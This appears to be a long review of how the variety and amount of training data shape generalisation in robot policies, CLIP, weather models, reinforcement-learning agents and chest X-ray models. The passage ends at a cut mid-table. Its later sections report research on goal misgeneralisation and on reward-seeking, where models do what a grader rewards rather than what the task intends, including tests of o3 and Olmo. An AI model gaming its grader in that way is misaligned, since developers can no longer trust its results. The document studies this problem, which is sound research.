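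The researchers had not expected this. They point out that each house has several rooms, so the networks trained on far more distinct backgrounds than the number of houses suggests. They also propose that variety in object shapes and ways of grasping matters more for this task than variety in backgrounds. Extra backgrounds may also have been less useful because the image network had already learned from a large collection of ordinary pictures. The researchers add that a firmer conclusion may require tests with fewer houses.

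Another likely reason is that the simulator randomly varied the lighting, surface textures, friction and camera positions, so two demonstrations in one house could look very different. The test with the real robot was also imprecise. Each network made 30 attempts in a single workroom, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### What counts as one environment

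The studies use the word "environment" for very different things:

| Study | One environment | Number compared | Total data | Effect of more environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | A generated game level | 100 to 16,000, and unlimited | Fixed training time | Large |
| Lai and colleagues | A system of equations | Up to 20,000 | Fixed | Regular improvement |
| Lin, Hu and colleagues | A real place with its own lighting and clutter | 1 to 32 | Both fixed and varied | Large |
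| Xue and colleagues | A background for the robot's workspace | 1 to 8 real, 1 to 32 simulated | Fixed | Large with real scenes, smaller in simulation |
| *MolmoB0T* | A simulated house with several rooms | Different numbers of houses | Fixed at 50,000 demonstrations | Small |

A simple calculation shows how large and small effects can both be right. Suppose a model has to estimate one quantity, which varies between environments with variance $B$ and between examples from the same environment with variance $W$. With $E$ environments and $N$ examples in total, spread evenly, the expected squared error is

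$$\frac{B}{E}+\frac{W}{N}.$$

Let $B = 1$ and $W = 25$. With four environments and 400 examples, doubling the number of environments without changing the total number of examples reduces the error by 40%, while doubling the number of examples from the same four environments reduces it by only 10%. With 5,000 environments and 50,000 examples, doubling the environments reduces the error by only 14%, while doubling the examples reduces it by 36%.

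These percentages are only an illustration, because a robot's network has to learn much more than one quantity. But the two robot experiments differ in the same way. Lin, Hu and colleagues had few environments, at most 32, with about 100 usable demonstrations in each, whereas the *MolmoB0T* experiment on volume had 5,000 houses with only two to ten demonstrations in each.

A count of rooms or houses also leaves out changes that can occur in any of them, such as moving the camera. In real tests in four rooms, the main *MolmoB0T* network succeeded in 79% of trials, compared with 39% for a version of π0.5 tuned on DROID, a large collection of real demonstrations. DROID's external cameras are mostly near the robot's left or right shoulder. In the kitchen, where the test camera was also near a shoulder, the two networks succeeded in 70% and 63% of trials. In the other three rooms, where the camera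 was elsewhere, they averaged 82% and 31%. The rooms differed in other ways too, and one test took place on a bed instead of a table, but the pattern suggests that extra camera positions in the training data would have helped π0.5 more than extra homes.

### More hours of the same mixture

Many large robot projects increase volume without measuring variety separately. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, compares models trained on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data. Each smaller collection was part of the larger ones and had nearly the same mixture of sources. The test covered 100 tasks with ten trials each, in scenes and with objects that were absent from training. The success rates on two types of robot were:

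| Hours of data | G1-OP, over half of the data | G2-90D, under 2% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

These results show that more data of the same general kind can keep helping, with no sign of a ceiling at 30,000 hours. They don't show that volume matters more than variety, because a larger sample from the same mixture usually contains more scenes, objects and rare actions, even if each source's share stays the same. The models could also train for longer on the larger collections. All four models started from components that had already trained on more than 30,000 hours, so "300 hours" refers only to the last stage of training.

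The results for individual skills show more about what the extra hours contributed. AgiBot's researchers sorted the tasks into 20 groups by skill and counted the hours of training data for each. Leaving out closing things, which was mechanically very easy, they found a strong correlation (0.80) between success and the amount of data for that skill. In their fitted curve, ten times as many hours multiply the odds of success by about seven, which would raise a success rate from 10% to 44%.

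Wiping and sweeping involve similar movements, but the robot succeeded in 77% of wiping trials, with 824 hours of relevant data, and in only 3% of sweeping trials, with 65 hours. Zips had 16 hours of data, and neither robot succeeded with one in 240 trials. Common skills may also be easier, so the correlation doesn't prove that more data would improve performance on the rare ones. But difficulty doesn't easily explain why the success rate for straightening objects, which had 511 hours of data, stayed at 0% in the three smaller models and reached 30% in the largest.

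Language showed a similar pattern. The largest model usually reached for the right object when an instruction named its type or colour, but did so in only 13% of picking trials when the instruction gave its ordinal position, such as "second from the left". Such phrases made up 0.13% of the training instructions. Rarity alone does not explain the failures, because phrases about shape were also rare, at 0.67%, and the model followed 90% of them.

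Data from one robot also seemed to help another. Six skill groups had less than two hours of data from the G2-90D. In five of them, the model had no successes when trained on the smallest collection but some when trained on the largest, presumably because it learned much of what it needed from other robots.

### Fine tolerances

A factory robot may need to do one job very precisely, in a setting that hardly changes. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, studied how much data this takes. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm puts a square peg into a hole, with a clearance of between 4 and 10 mm. They found that the number of demonstrations $N$ needed for a given success rate follows

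$$\log N=\frac{m}{P-c}+n,$$

where $P$ is the clearance, $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is the smallest clearance the system can approach however much data it gets. As $P$ gets close to $c$, the number of demonstrations rises extremely fast. With logarithms to base 2, which make the paper's fitted values consistent with one another, a success rate of 50% takes about 430 demonstrations at 10 mm, 1,900 at 5 mm and 7,300 at 4 mm. For a success rate of 90% at 5 mm, the formula gives about 300,000, though this is an extrapolation from much smaller datasets.

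The limit $c$, initially 2.35 mm, rose to 3.85 mm without the camera on the robot's wrist and fell to 1.27 mm when the demonstrations showed the peg going straight in, without small corrections at the entrance. Clear demonstrations mattered more than a reliable demonstrator. The program that produced these direct demonstrations failed about half the time at 5 mm, but the researchers kept only its successes.

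The limit also fell, to 1.00 mm, when Xu and colleagues varied only the objects' positions, not their angles and sizes. The test became narrower along with the training data, so the experiment shows that a narrower job takes less data, but not whether variety in training makes a robot less precise at the same job. In another task, rolling a ball to a target, extra data had no predictable effect until the researchers used a larger network. All these results come from simulation, usually with one training run for each combination of clearance and data size.

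### What a training set should contain

For a single robot task with few environments, the best-supported plan is to collect around 50 demonstrations in one place and then move to another. Existing collections can be hard to judge by this standard when they cover many tasks, because the number of environments for each task is what matters. *MolmoB0T* reports that Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of real robot data, has 1.4 million demonstrations from 311 environments. That is about 4,500 per environment, far more than 50, but they are spread over 527 tasks.

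The new places should differ in ways that the robot will encounter in use. Ten kitchens recorded from the same camera position do little to prepare it for a different camera position, and simulated houses that differ only in background may add little if the image network already handles new backgrounds. Each skill and each kind of instruction also needs enough examples, since a large dataset can include only 16 hours of zips. For work with fine tolerances, a better sensor or clearer demonstrations may help more than additional data of either kind.

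Before paying for more data, a developer can test whether to collect it from new environments or from existing ones. The developer trains one network on all the examples from half of the environments, and another on half of the examples from every environment, so the total amount of data is the same. Both are then tested on environments that neither was trained on. If the network trained on more environments does clearly better, the next part of the budget should go to new environments. If the two do equally well, training a third network on all the data will show whether more examples from the existing environments would help.

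## Whether the test environments were new to the model

A team that records robot demonstrations in 32 kitchens knows which kitchens are in its training data, but developers who gather training data from the web often don't know which environments it covers. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. It did well on sketches, cartoons and paintings, which image benchmarks had long treated as unseen styles. That may be because it learned to recognise objects in any style, but it may also have trained on many sketches and cartoons, since they are common on the web.

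Test data can overlap with training data in two ways. Sample contamination means the training data contains test items or near copies of them. Domain contamination means it contains the kind of environment that the test treats as unseen, even if no test item is duplicated. Suppose a benchmark consists of 50,000 pencil sketches. Deleting all copies and near copies of them from the training data removes the sample contamination. If two million other pencil sketches remain, a good score is evidence that the model can generalise to new sketches, but not that it can handle a new style.

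### Training CLIP without drawings

Deleting copies is the easier step, because a program can search for similar images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, note that CLIP still did well after earlier work had removed near copies of the test images. But they also found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million images left in that training set were drawings, paintings or other "renditions". They therefore set out to remove the whole category:

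1. They started with LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million captioned web images without near duplicates.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these images by hand. Images with fine texture counted as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixed or unclear cases as ambiguous.
3. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labels and set them strictly, so that about 98% of the images a classifier accepted belonged in its category.
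4. They applied the classifiers to the whole collection and kept only the accepted images.

The filtering produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The strict setting also discarded more than half of the natural images. In several standard test sets, at least 5% of the images were from the wrong category, so the researchers cleaned those sets too.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. Average accuracies on the cleaned tests were:

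| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them, while its accuracy on natural images hardly changed. On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate as the one trained on the random sample, at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images. Adding more natural images therefore doesn't seem to close the gap, although nobody has run the same experiment on billions of images.

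The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, such as collages, which could explain some of its advantage. But they can't explain the results in the second and third rows, because those training sets contain only natural images and renditions.

The model trained on natural images learned something that carried over to the tests, since its accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance for hundreds of categories. Some of that accuracy may come from contamination, because a classifier that is right 98% of the time could have let about a million wrong images into LAION-Natural. In another experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to natural training sets of different sizes. The more natural images a set contained, the fewer renditions it took to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Models learned features from photographs that were useful for drawings, but adding a few drawings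 helped much more than adding many photographs.

They also looked for the best mixture at a fixed total size. The text of their paper puts the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but a caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, so only an even mix falls in both ranges. Even a smaller share of renditions can help. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by 0.7 points and raised it on renditions by 23 points. On these figures, the replacement improves average accuracy if more than about 3% of a user's images are renditions.

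### What newer methods add to a pretrained model

Many recent methods for domain generalisation start from a model like CLIP, train it further on some of a benchmark's environments, and test it on the rest. Their scores on the DomainBed collections are much higher than those from 2020, but the improvement could come from the methods or the starting model. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two effects.

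They measured how well the pretrained model already connected each test image $I$ with its correct label, written as a phrase $T$ such as "a photo of a dog". One part of the model, $f$, turns the image into a list of numbers, and another part, $g$, does the same for the phrase. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{alignment}(I,T)=\frac{\langle f(I),\,g(T)\rangle}{\|f(I)\|\,\|g(T)\|}.$$

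The score is computed before the model has any training on the benchmark, yet it strongly predicted accuracy after that training. Accuracy was close to perfect on the images with the highest scores and close to zero on those with the lowest. The similarity between a test image and the nearest image in the pretraining data was a weak predictor by comparison. Having similar images in the pretraining data is apparently not enough if the model hasn't learned to connect them with the right word.

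Accuracy near zero sounds worse than it is, because many of the lowest-scoring images had the wrong label. The researchers therefore discarded images with scores below 0.15. They also discarded those above 0.4, which often had the object's name written in the picture. They divided the rest at 0.21, roughly where accuracy began to climb, into a well-matched part called DomainBed-IP (in-pretraining) and a poorly matched part called DomainBed-OOP (out-of-pretraining). Average accuracies over five collections were:

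| Method | DomainBed-IP | DomainBed-OOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Pooled training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MIRO with MPA (2022) | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood (2023) | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| VL2V-SD (2024) | 81.6% | 53.7% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% |

MIRO keeps the model's features close to the pretrained ones, and MPA averages the weights over the course of training. On the poorly matched images, neither of the later methods improved on the combination of MIRO and MPA, though all three approaches beat pooled training by a clear margin. The best of them closed about one-third of the gap between pooled training and training on the test environment for poorly matched images, compared with about two-thirds for well-matched ones.

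A low alignment score may indicate that a picture is difficult. Images of small objects tended to have lower scores, and even models trained on the test environment did worse on DomainBed-OOP. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because on the poorly matched wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita, the best method reached 24.9%, while a model also trained on photographs from the test location reached 83.2%. Those pictures contain enough information to identify the animal, but the methods couldn't learn how to use it from other locations. The name "out-of-pretraining" is slightly misleading, since the score measures what the model learned, not whether similar pictures were in its training data.

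### Leakage through time

When models forecast time series, such as electricity demand or sales, their training and test data can also overlap in time. Suppose a model trains on monthly demand in 50 cities up to the end of 2020 and is then tested on forecasting 2020 in a 51st city. The test might count as zero-shot because the 51st series was absent from training, but the training data include how demand changed in the other cities during that spring's lockdowns. If half of the variance in demand comes from events that all the cities share, a model that has memorized the effects of those events can have half the mean squared error of one that always predicts the average, even if it has no ability to forecast future demand.

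A series can also reappear in a different form, such as daily totals of hourly readings, which a search for exact copies would miss. Testing only on dates after the end of the training data prevents both problems. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) did this by testing four AI weather models on 2022, which none of them had trained on. But later dates don't rule out domain contamination, because next summer's weather may closely resemble that of earlier summers.

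### Cyclones stronger than any in training

The most direct way to test whether a model depends on a kind of example is to remove those examples from the training data and train again. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step for longer forecasts. A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

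The air pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm strengthens. The researchers prepared five versions of the training data, which covered 1979 to 2015:

- all of the data
- the data without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data
- the data with a random quarter removed but all the strong cyclones kept
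- the data without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which they defined as storms with pressures below 970 hPa.

Networks trained with strong cyclones predicted the growth of such storms fairly well, though the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. Networks trained without them predicted storms barely stronger than any in their training data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones kept the pressure above 980 hPa for five days, while almost all forecasts from the networks trained with them fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in training, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken. Removing a random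 quarter of the training data did no harm, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

Ordinary scores did not reveal this problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. A forecaster who relied on those scores would have expected a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming.

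Removing strong cyclones from the training data for a single ocean worsened the forecasts much less. The networks still predicted that every tested storm in that ocean would intensify, and the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the fully trained networks. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) fits this pattern too. It describes a cyclone model that was trained only on the Western North Pacific and worked well in five other ocean basins.

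This helped only when the storms worked in the same way. Winter storms outside the tropics can also have pressures below 988 hPa, and they remained in every training set. They didn't help the networks with tropical cyclones, probably because winter storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water.

### Record rain in Dubai

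In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the highest figure for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that the training data contained many similar storms with as much rain or more in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The models could predict the storm because rain this heavy was new to the area but not to the training data as a whole.

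To test whether GraphCast relied on those storms, they capped the rainfall in similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours and trained the model further on the altered data. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns well. This is good evidence that storms elsewhere determined the rainfall forecast. It is weaker evidence of how a model would perform if it had never seen such storms, because the altered data trained GraphCast to predict little rain from them.

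Training on comparable events isn't always enough either. In the five heaviest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, about 90 to 100 mm of rain fell in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted maximums of only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this underestimate to neural networks' tendency to smooth out small-scale detail.

Some evidence suggests that models can go beyond their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a program that generates rainfall patterns. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training data, and StormGen still produced storms in the withheld range of duration and intensity. But it received each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to generate an extreme storm,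 whereas a forecasting model has to predict that an extreme storm is coming without being told.

### Whether users should care

Supporters of broad training data can accept all these findings, because someone who wants to know whether Dubai will flood need not care that the model learned about such storms from other places.

Recent weather results give this reply considerable support. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind compared with a physics-based model. Van Velthoven and colleagues respond that those AI models predicted a single value, close to the average of the possible outcomes. If 38 °C and 42 °C are equally likely, such a model predicts 40 °C, which is two degrees too low when the temperature reaches 42 °C. They instead tested models that produce a range of forecasts. In two-day forecasts, these models' errors for temperatures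 beyond local records were 18% to 34% lower for heat and 34% to 41% lower for cold than those of the leading physics-based system. Results for wind were mixed.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found a similar advantage. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based system's range, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, one of the AI models. The difference was smaller against weather station readings, at 62–63% for the physics-based system and 50–52% for the two AI models tested. The researchers say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, but show that such limits don't currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than physics-based ones.

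These studies don't contradict the cyclone experiment. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a local record may resemble weather the model has seen elsewhere. The tendency to predict averages can't explain the failure on cyclones, because all the networks in that experiment had the same training objective and only their data differed.

Cyclone strength is still harder than heat for general AI weather models to predict. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of 2025 cyclones. One AI model, FGN, predicted storm locations better than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. More suitable training data may fix this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather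 data. It forecast storm strength better than specialised regional models did.

The argument for breadth holds when the training data covers what the user will encounter and the test cases resemble the user's own. For example, an app that identifies objects in cartoons can rely on a model trained on millions of cartoons. The argument fails for an event stronger than anything comparable in the training data, and a warming climate makes some such events more likely. It also fails for environments that are rare on the web. CLIPood averaged 78.1% accuracy on the undivided DomainBed collections, but a user whose pictures resemble those in DomainBed-OOP should expect about 57%, and possibly much less for images from wildlife cameras.

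Developers who plan to use a model's training method on other data also need to know why the model succeeded. A company might train a model only on its own captioned photographs and expect it to recognize drawings because CLIP did. The 17.8% from LAION-Natural would be a better guide to that model's performance on drawings than the roughly 40% from the mixed collections.

Users often can't inspect a commercial model's training data, but they can test the model on unpublished cases from their own site. With 400 randomly chosen and correctly labelled cases, the measured accuracy will usually be within five percentage points of the true accuracy at that site. For events too rare to collect, such as Category 5 cyclones, the developer would have to remove similar events from the training data and train the model again. Sun and colleagues needed about seven days on four data-centre processors to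 train each of their 25 FourCastNet networks, and newer weather models need much more computing to train.

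## Whether the behaviour that carries over is the one intended

Forecasts of the strongest cyclones failed when the networks had never learned how such storms grow. A frozen model can also fail in a new environment when it keeps its skills but uses them for something its developers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation, and were the first to demonstrate it experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to become more likely to take actions that lead to reward.

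### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, the game in which Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels. Only the coin gives a reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

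Going right and getting the coin earn the same reward in every training level, so an agent can't learn from the training data which one is intended, and going right seems to be easier to learn. Adding more levels with the coin at the end doesn't change this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A method that searches for stable relationships would have the same problem, because going right led to reward in every training level.

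Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects about 55% of randomly placed ones in passing, it misses 45% of the coins in 2% of the levels and so loses less than 1% of the total reward. That small loss was apparently enough for the agent to learn to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later replication, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it.

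Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the area where it could appear during training. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large, so the small share that worked in CoinRun isn't enough in every environment.

It can also be hard to tell which wrong rule a model has learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right or to head for the end wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. But the critic, the part of the model that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different rules, neither of which involved the coin.

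In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow line. When the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it picked the gem 89% of the time. The training data didn't show whether colour or shape mattered.

To separate this kind of failure from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

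The probability $p_{\text{agt}}$ averages over goals $R$ that the agent might be pursuing, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ averages over behaviours $d$ that serve no goal, with each goal or behaviour weighted by its prior probability $\eta$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment while $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a memorised path on which the agent got stuck.

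### More traces, more tasks or more environments

The same question arises for language-model agents that use tools such as websites and databases. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three ways to give them more training. They define an environment as a set of executable rules, which determine what the agent can do, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. This is narrower than the usual meaning in domain generalisation. For an agent that books flights, the three kinds of scaling might look like this:

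| What increases | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Traces (records of attempts) | The rules and the kinds of task | More attempts to book a single ticket |
| Tasks | The rules | Refunds and group bookings in the same system |
| Environments | Not necessarily anything | Booking systems with other commands and error messages |

A new environment has to differ in a way the agent can detect. If two booking systems run on different code but respond identically to every series of actions the agent might try, they count as one environment.

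Zhang and colleagues argue that the last kind of scaling matters most for agents that have to work under unfamiliar rules. Let $V(E)$ be an agent's average success in environment $E$. Adding tasks in one environment $E_0$ improves $V(E_0)$, but success elsewhere may differ by

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\,|V(E)-V(E_0)|\,\big].$$

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time in its training system, and 50% and 70% of the time in two equally common new ones, $\Delta$ is 30 percentage points. The formula shows that success in one system needn't carry over, but not that training on more systems would close the gap, or would do so better than adding tasks. This position paper reports no new experiment, and it accepts that more tasks can be enough for an agent that will only ever use one stable interface.

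Experimental evidence from elsewhere is indirect. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, trained tool-using agents on only 400 problems, with a staged curriculum, rewards for partial progress and more helpful error messages. For example, when an agent tried to book a flight without looking up the airport code, the system replied that the code was invalid instead of reporting that no route was available. One model's score on an unfamiliar benchmark rose from 8.5% to 15.0%. The method changed the feedback and the order of training but did not add environments.

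CoinRun is hard to fit into a ranking of the three. Moving the coin leaves the game's actions, physics and feedback unchanged, so by Zhang and colleagues' definitions it creates a new task, not a new environment. Yet training on a few such tasks fixed a failure that training on 100,000 ordinary levels had not. Training in many environments can also leave a similar failure in place. If the cheapest suitable flight came first in the list in a thousand different booking systems, an agent could learn to pick the first flight in all of them.

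### Why variety may favour seeking reward

Some unintended rules work in every training environment, and more varied training may make them more common. An important example is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whatever the task was meant to achieve. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, because every training environment has a reward.

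Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The basic idea of selection is easiest to see in the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that a separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), applies to reinforcement learning. Let $m_i$ measure how strongly response $i$ shows a trait, and let $w_i$ be the weight that training gives to that response. The average level of the trait then changes by

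$$\Delta\bar m=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,m_i)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w_i\,\Delta m_i]}{\bar w}.$$

The first term is selection, which makes a trait more common if the responses that show it get more weight. The second is transmission, which covers changes in the trait score of a given response.

Suppose a fifth of responses show a trait and earn an average reward of 0.9, while the rest average 0.4. If selection weights each response in proportion to its reward, and the scores of individual responses don't change, one round raises the share with the trait from 20% to 36%. Actual training moves in much smaller steps. The trait only has to correlate with higher reward, not cause it.

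Training in varied environments favours general strategies because each trick that works in only one environment gets less practice. Suppose such a trick raises the reward by 0.5 per step in its own environment, and a general strategy raises it by 0.1 per step everywhere. Over 1,000 training steps in a single environment, the trick's total advantage is 500 and the general strategy's is 100. If the 1,000 steps are split evenly across 100 environments, each with its own trick, every trick gets ten steps and a total advantage of 5, while the general strategy still gets 100.

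*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* holds that the outcome depends both on selection and on how likely each pattern was beforehand. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold reduction in its starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor for it to dominate. Puria (2026) explains in *Puria's Shortform* that, in this model, a well-rewarded behaviour strengthens both a skill and the motivation behind it, and each spreads to other domains according to how similar those domains are.

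So far, researchers have tested the accounting more than the prediction about variety. Van der Weij and colleagues verified their framework on several training pipelines. *Trait Hitchhiking* trained a language model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked features inside the network. It changed only the layers after the measured features, which removed the Price equation's transmission term. The equation described the changes accurately, and a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, though the size could differ. Because the experiment used only one set of mathematics problems, it couldn't test the effect of adding environments.

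Evidence is also mixed on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a 2026 blog post by vigji, tried this on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Both tests compare stages of training, so neither isolates the effect of variety. *Select and Improve* (2026) observed that reinforcement learning matched different types of problem with different strategies already present in the pretraining data, so a single general strategy is not inevitable.

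Reward-seeking would be harder to remove than the CoinRun agent's habit. Moving the coin worked because the reward moved with it, so the intended behaviour earned more than the habit wherever the two differed. Seeking reward differs from doing the task as intended only where the grader makes a mistake, and there seeking reward earns more. Adding environments with accurate graders doesn't help, because both behaviours earn the same reward in them, and adding environments with faulty graders teaches the model to seek reward.

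### Alignment training in new situations

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, for example by being honest. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of this training on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model family. Training directly on cases like those in one test improved the score on that test, but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

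One explanation is that a model can do well on cases like the test by learning a rule tied to their format or plot. Such a rule doesn't help much in advising someone else, so the advice cases may have led the model to learn something more general. But the training materials differed in several ways, including how much discussion of reasons they contained, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

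In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Two other results are more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Public benchmarks could already measure these failures, so the agents knew what to train against. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated an OpenAI finding that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improves behaviour more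 broadly. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, the improvement extended to subjects absent from its training, but it was much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their synthetic data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

### Cases that separate the rules

Variety in training data helps with this problem only if it separates the intended rule from its rivals. For each plausible rival, the data must include cases where the rival and the intended rule lead to different actions, and the rewards or labels in those cases must be correct. If the booking agent's training lists always start with the cheapest suitable flight, shuffling some of them would do more to separate "choose the cheapest suitable flight" from "choose the first flight" than adding a hundred booking systems that use the same order. One case can rule out several rivals. Suppose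 the reward in a maze has always been a yellow line on the right, and the intended rule is to go to the line. A case with a rewarded red line on the left and an unrewarded yellow gem on the right counts against both colour and position as the rule. Results on such cases should be scored separately, because a good average can hide failures on them.

Developers can only build these cases for rivals they have thought of, and few people would have guessed that the critic in CoinRun assigned a high value to the wall. Deliberately odd tests, like the permeable wall, can reveal unexpected rules before deployment. For reward-seeking, someone also has to find the cases where the grader is wrong and correct the reward.

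## What happened when frozen models were used at new sites

Trying a model in a new place may reveal a wrong rule that nobody thought to test for. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the neural networks on images from NIH and Mount Sinai and kept all the Indiana images for testing.

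Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data scored 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. It looks as if the network lost much of its skill at the new site, but the results for single hospitals suggest otherwise:

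| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
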